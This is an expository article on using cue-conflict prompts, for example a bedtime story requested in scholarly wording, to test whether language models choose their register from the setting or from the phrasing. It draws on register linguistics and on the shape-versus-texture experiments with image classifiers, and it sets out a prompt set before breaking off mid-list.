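# Cue-conflict prompts for testing style norms in language models

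## What is a style norm, and what does a cue-conflict prompt test?

A cue-conflict prompt tests which of two conflicting signals governs the style of a language model's output. One signal comes from the situation the text is for, and the other comes from the words of the request. The general method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes how an experimenter supplies two conflicting cues to the same quantity and uses the answer to infer how much weight each cue received. The version for style adapts a computer vision test that uses images with conflicting cues. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes one such image, a cat outline filled with elephant skin.

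The following request is an example of a cue-conflict prompt:

> Compose a narrative suitable for pre-sleep recitation to a five-year-old child. The narrative should depict the separation of a juvenile rabbit from its maternal caregiver, the subsequent restoration of proximity, and the resultant onset of sleep.

The request is for a bedtime story, in the language of a journal article. One possible answer follows the situation:

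> Little Rabbit could not find Mummy. He looked under the tree. He looked behind the big log. "Here I am!" said Mummy, and she gave him a hug. Then Little Rabbit shut his eyes and went to sleep.

Another follows the phrasing of the request:

> Following separation from its maternal caregiver, the juvenile rabbit commenced a systematic examination of the surrounding environment. Restoration of proximity coincided with a marked reduction in distress, and the onset of sleep occurred shortly thereafter.

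Both answers are illustrations, not output from a real model. They tell the same events and differ only in manner, so both would pass a check of the plot. Part of that difference can be counted. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how the context of use changes what models express, measures formality through six features of language, including Latinate vocabulary, word length and nominalisation. Nominalisation is the use of nouns with endings such as *-tion* and *-ity*, and the second sentence of the rabbit request alone has "separation", "restoration" and "proximity".

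### Setting, wording and register

The setting is the situation a text is for: its audience, purpose and genre. In the example, the audience is a five-year-old, the purpose is to settle the child for the night, and the genre is a story. The wording is the prompt's words and sentence patterns, whatever situation they describe. Since the prompt also conveys the setting in words, the distinction is between what the words describe and what kind of writing they belong to.

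Kinds of writing in this sense are registers, which the linguists Biber and Conrad define in *Register, Genre, and Style* as varieties of language associated with particular situations of use. They describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features that are common in it, and the functions that connect the features to the situation. Face-to-face conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are dealing with each other directly. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and has less need for these. "Ok, see ya later" is a normal way to end a conversation but would be very odd at the end of a textbook. A bedtime story has short sentences because the listener knows few words and is hearing the text, so cannot look back at an earlier line.

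Michael Halliday's older account breaks the situation into parts. In its first statement, from 1964 (quoted in Hasan 2014, *Towards a paradigmatic description of context*), Halliday and colleagues separate dialect, which depends on who is speaking, from register, which depends on what the language is for. They classify registers along three dimensions. Field is what is going on. Mode is the medium and the role of language in the activity. Tenor is the relation among the participants; the 1964 text called it "style of discourse", and Gregory proposed the present name in 1967. For the rabbit story, the field is telling a bedtime story, the tenor is that of an adult with a small child, and the mode is writing for reading aloud. A journal article differs on all three dimensions because it reports findings to specialists whom the author has mostly never met, in writing for silent reading.

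Registers have no sharp borders. Halliday and colleagues doubted that the dimension now called tenor would ever yield clearly separate registers, and *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration* notes that Halliday regarded "a register" as a convenient term for continuous variation along many dimensions. A cue-conflict prompt therefore needs two registers that differ greatly. If the setting were a newspaper and the wording were typical of a news magazine, nobody could tell which of the two an output followed.

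"Style" and "genre" can both be confused with register. Biber and Conrad reserve "style" for features that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. The phrase "style norm" uses the word in its looser everyday sense, and the norm governs register. Biber and Conrad use "genre" for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter begins and ends. Genre features may occur only once in a text, whereas register features occur throughout. A model could therefore open with "Once upon a time" and then write about "juvenile rabbits" and "maternal caregivers", taking its genre from the setting and its register from the wording.

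### Norms and regularities

A style norm is a standard for which register is appropriate in which setting, not just a regularity in how people write. People prefer to conform to a social norm because they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to. A habit that nearly everyone shares is not a norm if people would keep it whatever others did. The philosopher Bicchieri's example, in *The Grammar of Society*, is brushing one's teeth in the morning. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, which are similar to social norms except that conforming to them does not clash with self-interest. Most style norms are probably conventions too.

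Most picture books use short words, which is a regularity. There is also a norm, which people notice when a book departs from it. A parent who found scholarly prose in a picture book would take it for a mistake or a joke. A language model could reproduce the regularity by writing short words wherever they usually occur, without having any information about which register suits which audience.

People who evaluate models already apply standards of this kind. *LikeBench* (2025), which tests how likable a model's replies are to a particular user, includes a formality scale. A stiff reply to a casual user gets the lowest mark, while a reply that uses slang with a user who writes "lmao" about a film gets the highest. Matching the user's wording suits a chat about films because the user is also the audience. The same standard seems to favour the scholarly rabbit story, but the audience for that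 story is a child who will never see the prompt, so the simple story is appropriate even without a general rule that settings outrank wording. Even so, some users who phrase a request this oddly may want a parody.

### How a language model handles a prompt

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It answers a prompt in the same way, using the prompt as the starting text.

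Everything in the prompt can therefore affect every token of the answer, including both the scholarly phrasing and the mention of a five-year-old. The output so far is also part of the context. Once the first sentence contains "maternal caregiver", more scholarly prose becomes more likely, so an early lean towards one cue can grow.

Training gives some reason to expect either cue to influence the output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Scholarly sentences in ordinary documents tend to follow other scholarly sentences, which favours the wording. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. A request for a children's story would normally be paired with a story that a child could follow, which favours the setting. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models use words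 of obligation such as "must", makes a similar distinction: models absorb the norms of the registers in their training text, and tuning shifts the output towards the style that the feedback rewards.

Besides the two cues, a model's default style can affect its answer. This is the register it writes in when the prompt gives no style cue, and it need not be neutral. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that models used about as much formal language for prompts with a neutral context as for prompts set in news or school contexts. A formal answer to the rabbit request could therefore reflect the model's default style as well as the wording.

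The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and transforms these vectors through many layers to produce a prediction. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations. The prompt affects the output only through these activations.

### Two explanations of the same output

Suppose a user asks a model in plain language for a bedtime story, and the model writes a good one in short sentences and easy words. At least two mechanisms could produce this result.

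One possible mechanism is a lexical cue detector, which responds to particular words or phrases in any situation. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a set of lecture slides from Boston University, gives the example of a program that labels film reviews. It correctly labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative, but it only follows a word list: "great", "good" and "love" mean positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" mean negative, and anything else counts as positive. Those two reviews don't reveal the program's reliance on the list, but "The movie was never great" does, because the program labels it positive. A style detector might work similarly, with "bunny" and "sleepy" raising the probability of simple prose and "subsequent" and "resultant" raising that of scholarly prose.

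The other mechanism involves an abstract norm representation, which is internal information about which register suits a setting. This information must hold across different wordings, so it would be the same for "a bedtime story for a five-year-old" and for "something to read to my niece, who starts school this autumn, once she is under the covers". It must also extend to new settings, including ones that are rare in the training text, such as a fire-safety notice for children who are visiting a submarine. Finally, it must affect the output, because a network can carry information that has no effect on what it writes.

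Ordinary prompts cannot separate the two mechanisms because their setting and wording usually suggest the same register. People who ask for a children's story usually use plain words, and people who ask for an abstract usually sound like researchers. The table shows the four combinations of two settings and two kinds of wording.

| Setting | Wording of the prompt | Register if the setting decides | Register if the wording decides |
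|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | Plain | Simple | Simple |
| Journal article | Scholarly | Scholarly | Scholarly |
| Bedtime story | Scholarly | Simple | Scholarly |
| Journal article | Plain | Scholarly | Simple |

The predictions are the same in the top two rows, so no number of such prompts can distinguish them. They differ in the bottom two rows, and the rabbit request belongs to the third row. A prompt for the last row might read: "Write the start of a paper for sleep doctors. It is about kids who can't nod off when Mum is not there."

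Prompts in working systems often include even more cues for the same style. *ELLA* (2026) describes a social robot that tells stories to young children at home. Its designers prompt GPT-5 to write a 200-word story for ages 4 to 6, and they also specify short sentences, simple words and a warm tone. The extra instructions are sensible, but a suitable story from that prompt isn't evidence that GPT-5 would have written one without them.

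Research on register has met a similar problem. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models*, criticise earlier studies that had models continue a long passage of human writing. The passage already shows the patterns of the register, so the model only has to keep following them. They argue that this mainly assesses pretraining and not "an internal notion of register". Their own prompts describe a situation, such as an online forum where members post short stories, and leave the model to infer the register. This removes the sample text to imitate, but the phrasing of the prompt doesn't conflict with the situation. When they add human-written examples to the prompt, the examples and the situation again point to the same register.

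A cue-conflict prompt pairs wording that suggests one style with an audience that calls for another, such as a request in scholarly language for a rabbit story for a five-year-old. If the story comes out scholarly, the wording is probably the cause, provided that the model does not write that way by default. If it comes out simple, the scholarly wording did not determine the style, but a detector could still be responding to the phrase "five-year-old".

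Researchers can examine a model's activations as well as its outputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the intended audience, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is trained to split the activations into many directions, called features, each active on few inputs. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to see how the output changes.

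As of December 2026, no known published study uses this exact design to test style norms. The closest studies vary one part of it. In *A Universal Vibe*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) use sparse autoencoders and steering to investigate whether a model handles slang through separate surface forms in each language or through one abstract notion of informality. They keep the word constant and change its use, as with "fire" in a sentence about a big fire in London and in "That movie was straight fire", so that the register cannot be identified from the word alone. For one of their registers, spoken conversation, Nieth and colleagues keep the situation constant and vary the prompt's order, tone and formality to check whether their results are stable. Neither experiment pairs a setting with wording that belongs to a different setting.

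## What did the shape-versus-texture tests in vision show?

Cue-conflict prompts adapt a vision test that grew out of a disagreement about how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. These image classifiers pass an image through many layers of small filters. In the usual account, early layers detect edges, and later layers combine these into parts such as wheels and then into whole objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They compared it with the texture hypothesis that surface patterns matter more to CNNs than overall shape.

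Both views had some evidence. When researchers visualised what the later layers respond to, they often saw object parts. But CNNs could classify images with intact textures and scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. Some networks that could use only small patches of an image did well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs usually used to train such classifiers.

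### Why the cues had to conflict

Geirhos and colleagues started with the simplest way to compare the hypotheses, which is to remove one cue and see how well a network does with the other. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, clock and elephant. From these they made greyscale pictures, solid black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures typically showed skin or fur. The textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object together, such as a crowd of bottles, because the repetition forms a pattern.

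People and networks recognised almost all of the photographs, greyscale pictures and textures. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the line drawings.

This suggests that the networks depended on texture, but they could also have failed on the line drawings because drawings were unfamiliar. They had learned from photographs and had never processed anything like a line drawing. Such a change in the kind of input, called a domain shift, can lower accuracy whatever cues the new input contains. An image with conflicting shape and texture avoids much of this problem because it contains both cues, which makes it closer to a photograph. The network's answer then indicates which cue it followed.

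### How the experiment worked

Geirhos and colleagues made their conflict images with style transfer, an algorithm that combines the contours of one picture, such as a cat, with the texture statistics of another, such as elephant skin. The 160 photographs and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The researchers used 1,280 of these, with five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because the shape and texture belonged to the same category and so did not conflict.

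The researchers tested four CNNs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used only source images that all four networks classified correctly, and replaced any that failed. If a network could not recognise a clock texture by itself, its failure to answer "clock" on a conflict image would not be evidence that it relied more on shape than on texture.

Ten people saw the same images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The noise limited further processing in the brain, which made the comparison fairer because the networks process an image in a single pass. Participants were told to click on the object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture, and were also told, "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression".

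The score counts only the answers that name the shape category or the texture category of the image. If $N_s$ is the number of shape answers and $N_t$ the number of texture answers, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}$$

The formula excludes answers that name a third object. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, so such answers were not rare.

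People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' shape biases were much lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three labels were Indian elephant, indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

To find out where the preference came from, the researchers built a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by replacing the texture of each ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. The shape of a lemur still predicted the label "lemur", but its texture no longer did. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so the ordinary ResNet-50's low shape bias came from its training data.

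The researchers also confirmed that the new pictures had lost their useful textures by testing a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the right label 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on the stylised version. A normal ResNet-50 still reached 79% on the stylised version. Training on stylised pictures clearly changes which cue a network relies on, but it gives little or no gain in recognising how an object's parts fit together, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

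Some later models have a shape bias as high as people's, so a low shape bias is not a general property of machine vision. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested three text-to-image generators as classifiers on the same images and reports shape biases of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

### Were the two cues equally strong?

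A conflict is only a fair test of preference if both cues are easy enough to detect. In Geirhos and colleagues' images, the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Style transfer can also distort the contours. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) changed this balance while keeping the network, a standard ResNet-50, fixed. The original conflict images were edited by covering the background with a plain mask and then shrinking the object. Shrinking weakens texture more than shape, because texture fills an area and contours are lines. Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its area but half the length of its outline.

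| Version of the images | Shape bias | Images classified by either cue | Shape answers, out of all images | Texture answers, out of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| Masked, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| Masked, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

The same network went from a clear preference for texture to a strong preference for shape without any retraining. The last two columns, calculated by multiplying the reported figures, show how this happened. Masking the background tripled shape answers and cut texture answers by more than half, so the original backgrounds had a large effect. Shrinking the object from 50% to 25% reduced shape answers, but shape bias rose slightly because texture answers fell by a larger proportion. The 89.1% figure comes from images that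 the network mostly failed to classify by either cue.

Wolff and Wolff found the same dependence on strength in a simpler setting. They trained small networks on images that each combined two of ten features (shapes, textures and colours), then tested them on new combinations. The networks favoured whichever features covered more pixels. When the researchers made the large features small and the small ones large, the preferences reversed. After controlling for size, they found no strong preference for shape, texture or colour.

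The effect of the background also appears with a different method. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, borrowed a procedure from research on children. A child sees an object with a made-up name, then chooses which of two other objects has the same name. One matches the first object in shape and the other matches it in texture. For a network, the researchers compared the internal vectors for the three images and counted the closer match as the network's choice. Every trial gave an answer, so they didn't need to discard any.

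They then faded the background texture to white in steps, and shape bias rose in every model they tested. For the ordinary ResNet-50 it went from about 2% to slightly above 50%, and several other models ended between 70% and 80%. The pattern was very similar when they scored trained classifiers in the original way. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also came out fairly strongly biased towards shape, so a preference for shape is not evidence that a network has learned what shapes mean.

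The rabbit request has a similar imbalance. Every sentence is phrased in a scholarly way, while a few words near the start give the audience and the purpose. If a model answered it in scholarly prose, the reason could be that the prompt contains much more scholarly phrasing than information about audience and purpose, just as elephant skin covers both the cat and the background.

### Preference and reliance

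Even with balanced cues, a conflict test does not show how a network handles ordinary pictures, in which the cues agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguish a network's preference (which cue decides its answer when two cues disagree) from its reliance (how much accuracy it loses when one cue is weakened and nothing opposes it). A network might follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet lose little accuracy without it. It might also depend heavily on a cue that would lose in a conflict.

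To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one cue at a time:

- To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine surface detail while keeping edges fairly sharp.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a grid of three by three squares and shuffled them. The outline of the whole object is lost, but larger parts survive.
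- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a grid of six by six, which also breaks up the parts.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

They then divided the accuracy on each altered set by the accuracy on the original photographs. A score of 100% means the change did not affect accuracy.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
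|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was weaker, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They suggest this may also explain the original result. The "textures" in the conflict images contained colour and small pieces of contour, so a network that classified an image as an elephant based on its skin texture could have been responding partly to local shape.

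The comparison between 80% and 28% needs care because the two changes are not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that, by their combined measure, nearly the same filter left about half of the original texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the original shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the network's score more. Shuffled photographs also look unlike anything in normal training data, so this method brings back some of the domain shift that conflict images were supposed to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that the modern training recipe includes alterations that resemble the shuffling. This may explain part of its better score.

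The results still show that a low shape bias doesn't prove that a network relies heavily on texture. The features networks rely on also vary with the kind of image. In the same study, networks for satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was weaker, and networks for medical images depended more on colour.

The same distinction applies to style. Suppose a model writes simple bedtime stories whenever users ask in neutral language, but writes a scholarly one in response to the rabbit request. This model would follow the wording when the wording and the task conflict. But it wouldn't need plain wording to write simply in response to ordinary requests, because the mention of a bedtime story would be enough.

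### Could anyone recognise the cues?

Geirhos and colleagues checked their photographs and textures before combining them, but did not require both cues to remain recognisable afterwards. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

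The participants also disagreed with each other, more about texture than about shape. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect people who answered with the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. People and networks would still differ, but in what they can recognise as well as in what they prefer.

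Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to style transfer. The algorithm defines shape and texture by a neural network's internal features, which do not closely match the human concepts. The cues mix, so outlines from the texture picture can remain visible in the result. The method also does not control how strong each cue is. In one image, an elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape impossible to recognise.

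They also object to the scoring. The shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. The test also counts only 16 categories, although a network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels. If the network's top label for a picture is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", the test records "cat", because rabbit is not one of the 16. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, the CNNs they tested named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average, so most of their answers named neither. For ResNet-50, the restriction exaggerated how much the network recognised but barely changed the shape bias, which was 22% with the 16 categories and just under 20% with all the labels.

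Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that are easy to identify by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that are easy to identify by texture, such as strawberry. The shape images show white contours on a black background. The texture images show rearranged patches from inside the object, without its outline. In a parallel study, 66 people were 99% accurate on shape and 87% accurate on texture, with kappa values of 0.98 and 0.80.

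The measure is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct label among all the labels the network can give. For $N$ images, where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking for image $i$, it is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Each network gets separate scores for the shape images and the texture images, and it can do well or badly on both.

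On REFINED-BIAS, ResNet-50 scores about 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, which looks very different from its shape bias of 22% on the old conflict images. Separate scores are also useful for judging networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The ResNet-50 with the strongest training of one such type had a shape bias of 74% on the old images, but its REFINED-BIAS scores for both shape (0.43) and texture were lower than the ordinary network's, so the training had not made it better at using shape.

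However, REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent, rather than putting the cues in conflict. Two networks with equal scores for shape and texture could still behave differently when both cues appear in one picture, and one might follow the texture every time. So ResNet-50's near-equal scores do not contradict its low shape bias. The balance between shape and texture also depends on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, most of the effects they had expected from different training methods were no longer statistically significant.

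### What remains of the original finding

Instructions also affect shape bias, both in people and in models that accept images and text. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Prompts often steered models more successfully towards texture than towards shape, and they did not fully override a model's default preference.

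The broad claim that CNNs recognise objects by texture has not held up. Changing only the pictures reversed ResNet-50's preference, and a test of which features it relies on gave a different result. The comparison between people and networks is also less secure than it seemed. People could hardly recognise some of the textures, and the icons on the answer screen may also have pushed them towards shape because they showed the outlines of objects. Burgert and colleagues used written category names to avoid this.

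The effect of Stylized-ImageNet is better supported. Both versions of ResNet-50 were tested on the same conflict images with the same scoring, so the imbalance between the cues cannot by itself explain why one scored 22% and the other 81%. Training changed which cue the network followed in those images. A conflict test can show this kind of preference between two cues for a particular set of stimuli and scoring method.

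## How do you build a prompt whose wording and setting disagree?

A text version of the vision test replaces shape with setting and texture with wording. Just as a small patch is enough to recognise elephant skin, a short excerpt is enough to recognise a register, because the features that Biber and Conrad use to describe registers run through the whole text.

| Vision test | Style test |
|---|---|
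| Shape of a cat | Setting: a bedtime story for five-year-olds |
| Texture of elephant skin | Wording: scholarly phrasing |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Bedtime story requested in plain words |
| Black silhouette | Setting stated, events described in neutral words |
| Picture of skin alone | Scholarly phrasing with no stated setting |
| Style transfer | Rewriting the request in another register |
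| Choice among 16 categories | Free text, which someone has to score |

### Where the analogy fails

A prompt has to describe its setting in words, and those words have a register of their own, which can interfere with the test. Research with people has the same problem. In *Eye-tracking context formality effects in German and Japanese sentence processing*, Pescuma, Haneda and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of German speakers who read two sentences of context and then a sentence in which a policeman either "inhaftierte" (detained) or "schnappte" (nabbed) an activist. In the formal context, a police director lectured on a rivalry. In the informal one, an "Olle" (roughly, an old hag) stirred up the protesters. Readers spent about 600 milliseconds on the verb when its formality clashed with the context and 565 when it matched, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.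 Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret because the informal context contained slang, so the clash could have been between two kinds of vocabulary rather than between a word and a situation.

Describing both settings in similar, neutral words can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because the words that identify each setting, such as "bedtime" and "biologists", are also part of the prompt's wording.

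Wording also helps people infer the setting. *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects* (Pescuma, Serova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who asks a university clerk for a "Formular" (form) but calls the same document a "Wisch" (scrap of paper) when talking to a friend. Anyone who overheard the word could guess the situation. Researchers make similar guesses about prompts. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), which tests whether models can adjust an answer to different audiences, uses audiences from college students upwards because the wording of its test questions implied that the asker had been to college.

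Scholarly phrasing in a prompt makes it more likely that the user is an academic, is joking, or wants a parody, so an output that follows the wording could reflect a reasonable guess about the setting. In a cue-conflict image, by contrast, adding elephant skin to a cat doesn't make its outline any less like a cat. Stating the audience outright in the prompt reduces the need to guess.

Unlike an image, a request also tells the model what to do. If a user asks for a story about "maternal return", they might want that phrase used in the story. The grammar of a request can matter too. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) found that turning one block of commands in a coding assistant's instructions into statements of fact cut the variation in compliance across four languages by 81%, though the result comes from a single set of instructions and only just reached statistical significance.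 All versions of a test prompt should therefore give their command in the same form.

Finally, a language model writes a text instead of choosing a label, so it can mix registers or drift from one into the other. Some tests of style still force a choice. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) introduced one called STEL-Or-Content for systems that represent each sentence as a vector. As *StyleDistance* (2024) describes it, the system receives an anchor sentence and two candidates. One candidate has the anchor's style but different content, and the other paraphrases the anchor in a different style. The candidate whose vector is closer to the anchor's counts as the choice, so every trial has a clear result. But the test compares style with content, not wording with setting, and it measures how a system represents finished sentences rather than what a model would write.

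### A full set of prompts

The events in a prompt must be plausible in both settings. This rules out a talking dragon, which would be absurd in a journal, and a table of blood tests, which would be absurd in a picture book. A picture book could tell the story of a young rabbit that loses its mother and finds her again, and a biologist could report the same events as a field observation.

Each prompt starts with the line "Write a text of about 150 words that covers the events below." The table below gives the rest of each prompt.

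| Version | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Story, plain wording (cues agree) | The text is a bedtime story for parents to read to five-year-old children. A young rabbit can't find its mother at dusk. It looks under a tree and then behind a log. Its mother comes back and they touch noses. The young rabbit lies down next to her and soon goes to sleep. |
| Story, scholarly wording (conflict) | The text is a bedtime story for parents to read to five-year-old children. A juvenile rabbit cannot locate its mother at dusk; inspection beneath a tree precedes inspection behind a log. Following maternal return, the animals establish nasal contact; the juvenile assumes a recumbent position adjacent to the mother, with rapid sleep onset. |
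| Article, plain wording (conflict) | The text is a journal article for biologists who study wild rabbit behaviour. A young rabbit can't find its mother at dusk. It looks under a tree and then behind a log. Its mother comes back and they touch noses. The young rabbit lies down next to her and soon goes to sleep. |
| Article, scholarly wording (cues agree) | The text is a journal article for biologists who study wild rabbit behaviour. A juvenile rabbit cannot locate its mother at dusk; inspection beneath a tree precedes inspection behind a log. Following maternal return, the animals establish nasal contact; the juvenile assumes a recumbent position adjacent to the mother, with rapid sleep onset. |
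| Story setting only | The text is a bedtime story for parents to read to five-year-old children. A young rabbit is unable to find its mother at dusk. It searches beneath a tree and then behind a log. The mother returns, the animals touch noses, and the young rabbit settles beside her and falls asleep soon afterwards. |
| Article setting only | The text is a journal article for biologists who study wild rabbit behaviour. A young rabbit is unable to find its mother at dusk. It searches beneath a tree and then behind a log. The mother returns, the animals touch noses, and the young rabbit settles beside her and falls asleep soon afterwards. |
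| Plain wording only | A young rabbit can't find its mother at dusk. It looks under a tree and then behind a log. Its mother comes back and they touch noses. The young rabbit lies down next to her and soon goes to sleep. |
| Scholarly wording only | A juvenile rabbit cannot locate its mother at dusk; inspection beneath a tree precedes inspection behind a log. Following maternal return, the animals establish nasal contact; the juvenile assumes a recumbent position adjacent to the mother, with rapid sleep onset. |
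| No style cue | A young rabbit is unable to find its mother at dusk. It searches beneath a tree and then behind a log. The mother returns, the animals touch noses, and the young rabbit settles beside her and falls asleep soon afterwards. |

The two setting sentences have 13 words each, and the three event descriptions have 40 each. The plain description avoids "bunny" and "Mummy", which would reveal a young audience, and the scholarly one avoids phrases such as "the present study", which would reveal the genre.

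The set needs conflicts in both directions because a model that always wrote simply would seem to follow the setting in the story conflict and the wording in the article conflict.

The setting-only and wording-only prompts are the single-cue controls. They serve the same purpose as the vision experiment's requirement that every network recognise the source images before the researchers combined them. If a model writes a chatty article in response to both the article conflict and the article setting with neutral wording, the plain wording is probably not the cause. The wording-only prompts do not fully isolate wording, because a scholarly description hints at a scholarly setting even when none is stated.

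The no-cue prompt measures the model's default style, which varies with the model and the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the output for a "neutral" context was formal and had unusually many hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", which made it a distinct style. In *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of explanations for readers with different levels of education, GPT-4's explanations for prompts that named no audience were instead most similar to those for elementary and high school readers. Researchers therefore have to measure the default with the same model and the same events as in the conflict prompts.

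The neutral description isn't free of register either. It is ordinary adult prose, somewhat closer to the plain version than to the scholarly one.

### Where to put the conflicting wording

In the set above, the conflicting wording is in the request. It could also be in the opening of a text that the model has to continue:

> Continue this bedtime story for five-year-olds: "At dusk, a juvenile rabbit emerged from its burrow and failed to locate its mother. Inspection of the adjacent vegetation commenced immediately."

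A story opening in scholarly wording does conflict with the setting, but it also gives the model another reason to follow the wording. A story should usually continue in the manner in which it began, so a scholarly continuation is consistent with the text even though it is unsuitable for the child. The opening also gives the model a sample to imitate, the objection Nieth and colleagues raised against earlier studies of register. A model that follows the setting when the scholarly wording is in the request could easily follow the wording when it is in the opening, so researchers should keep results from the two placements separate. The continuation format has the advantage of working with models that have had no instruction tuning.

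The wording could also appear in the speech of a character:

> Write a bedtime story for five-year-olds in which Professor Hare tells a young rabbit, "Your maternal caregiver's absence is in all probability temporary."

A professor in a children's story may speak like a professor, so the setting and the wording don't really disagree. The contrast with the other characters can be the joke. A good answer might continue with "The little rabbit blinked. 'Is Mummy coming back?' he asked." The story would then contain both scholarly speech and simple narration, and both are appropriate.

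Fiction regularly contains more than one register. Egbert and Mahlberg (2020), in *Fiction—One Register or Two?*, split 44 nineteenth-century novels into the text inside quotation marks and the text outside them. They scored each part on a scale with informational prose at the low end, marked by many nouns and long words, and involved language at the high end, marked by many contractions and uses of "I" and "you". Speech in Dickens's novels averaged 24.5 and narration −2.0, while the other novelists averaged 20.1 and −4.0. Real face-to-face conversation scores 35.3 and biographies score −12.4. The division between speech and narration accounted for 83% of the variation in scores, and the difference between Dickens and the others accounted for 1%.

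The Professor Hare prompt reverses the usual pattern, because the speech is more formal than the narration. It can still serve as an extra control. If the narration also becomes scholarly, the wording of the quotation has affected parts of the story that it shouldn't have.

### Changing the wording without changing the content

*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, tested whether chat models give different advice to people who ask for the same thing but write differently. The setting is always a student asking about graduate schools, so the design has no conflict between cues. It is still a useful precedent for varying the wording, both for the method the researchers used and for the problems they ran into.

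They varied three properties of each request:

- There were four levels of writing complexity, from simple to highly formal.
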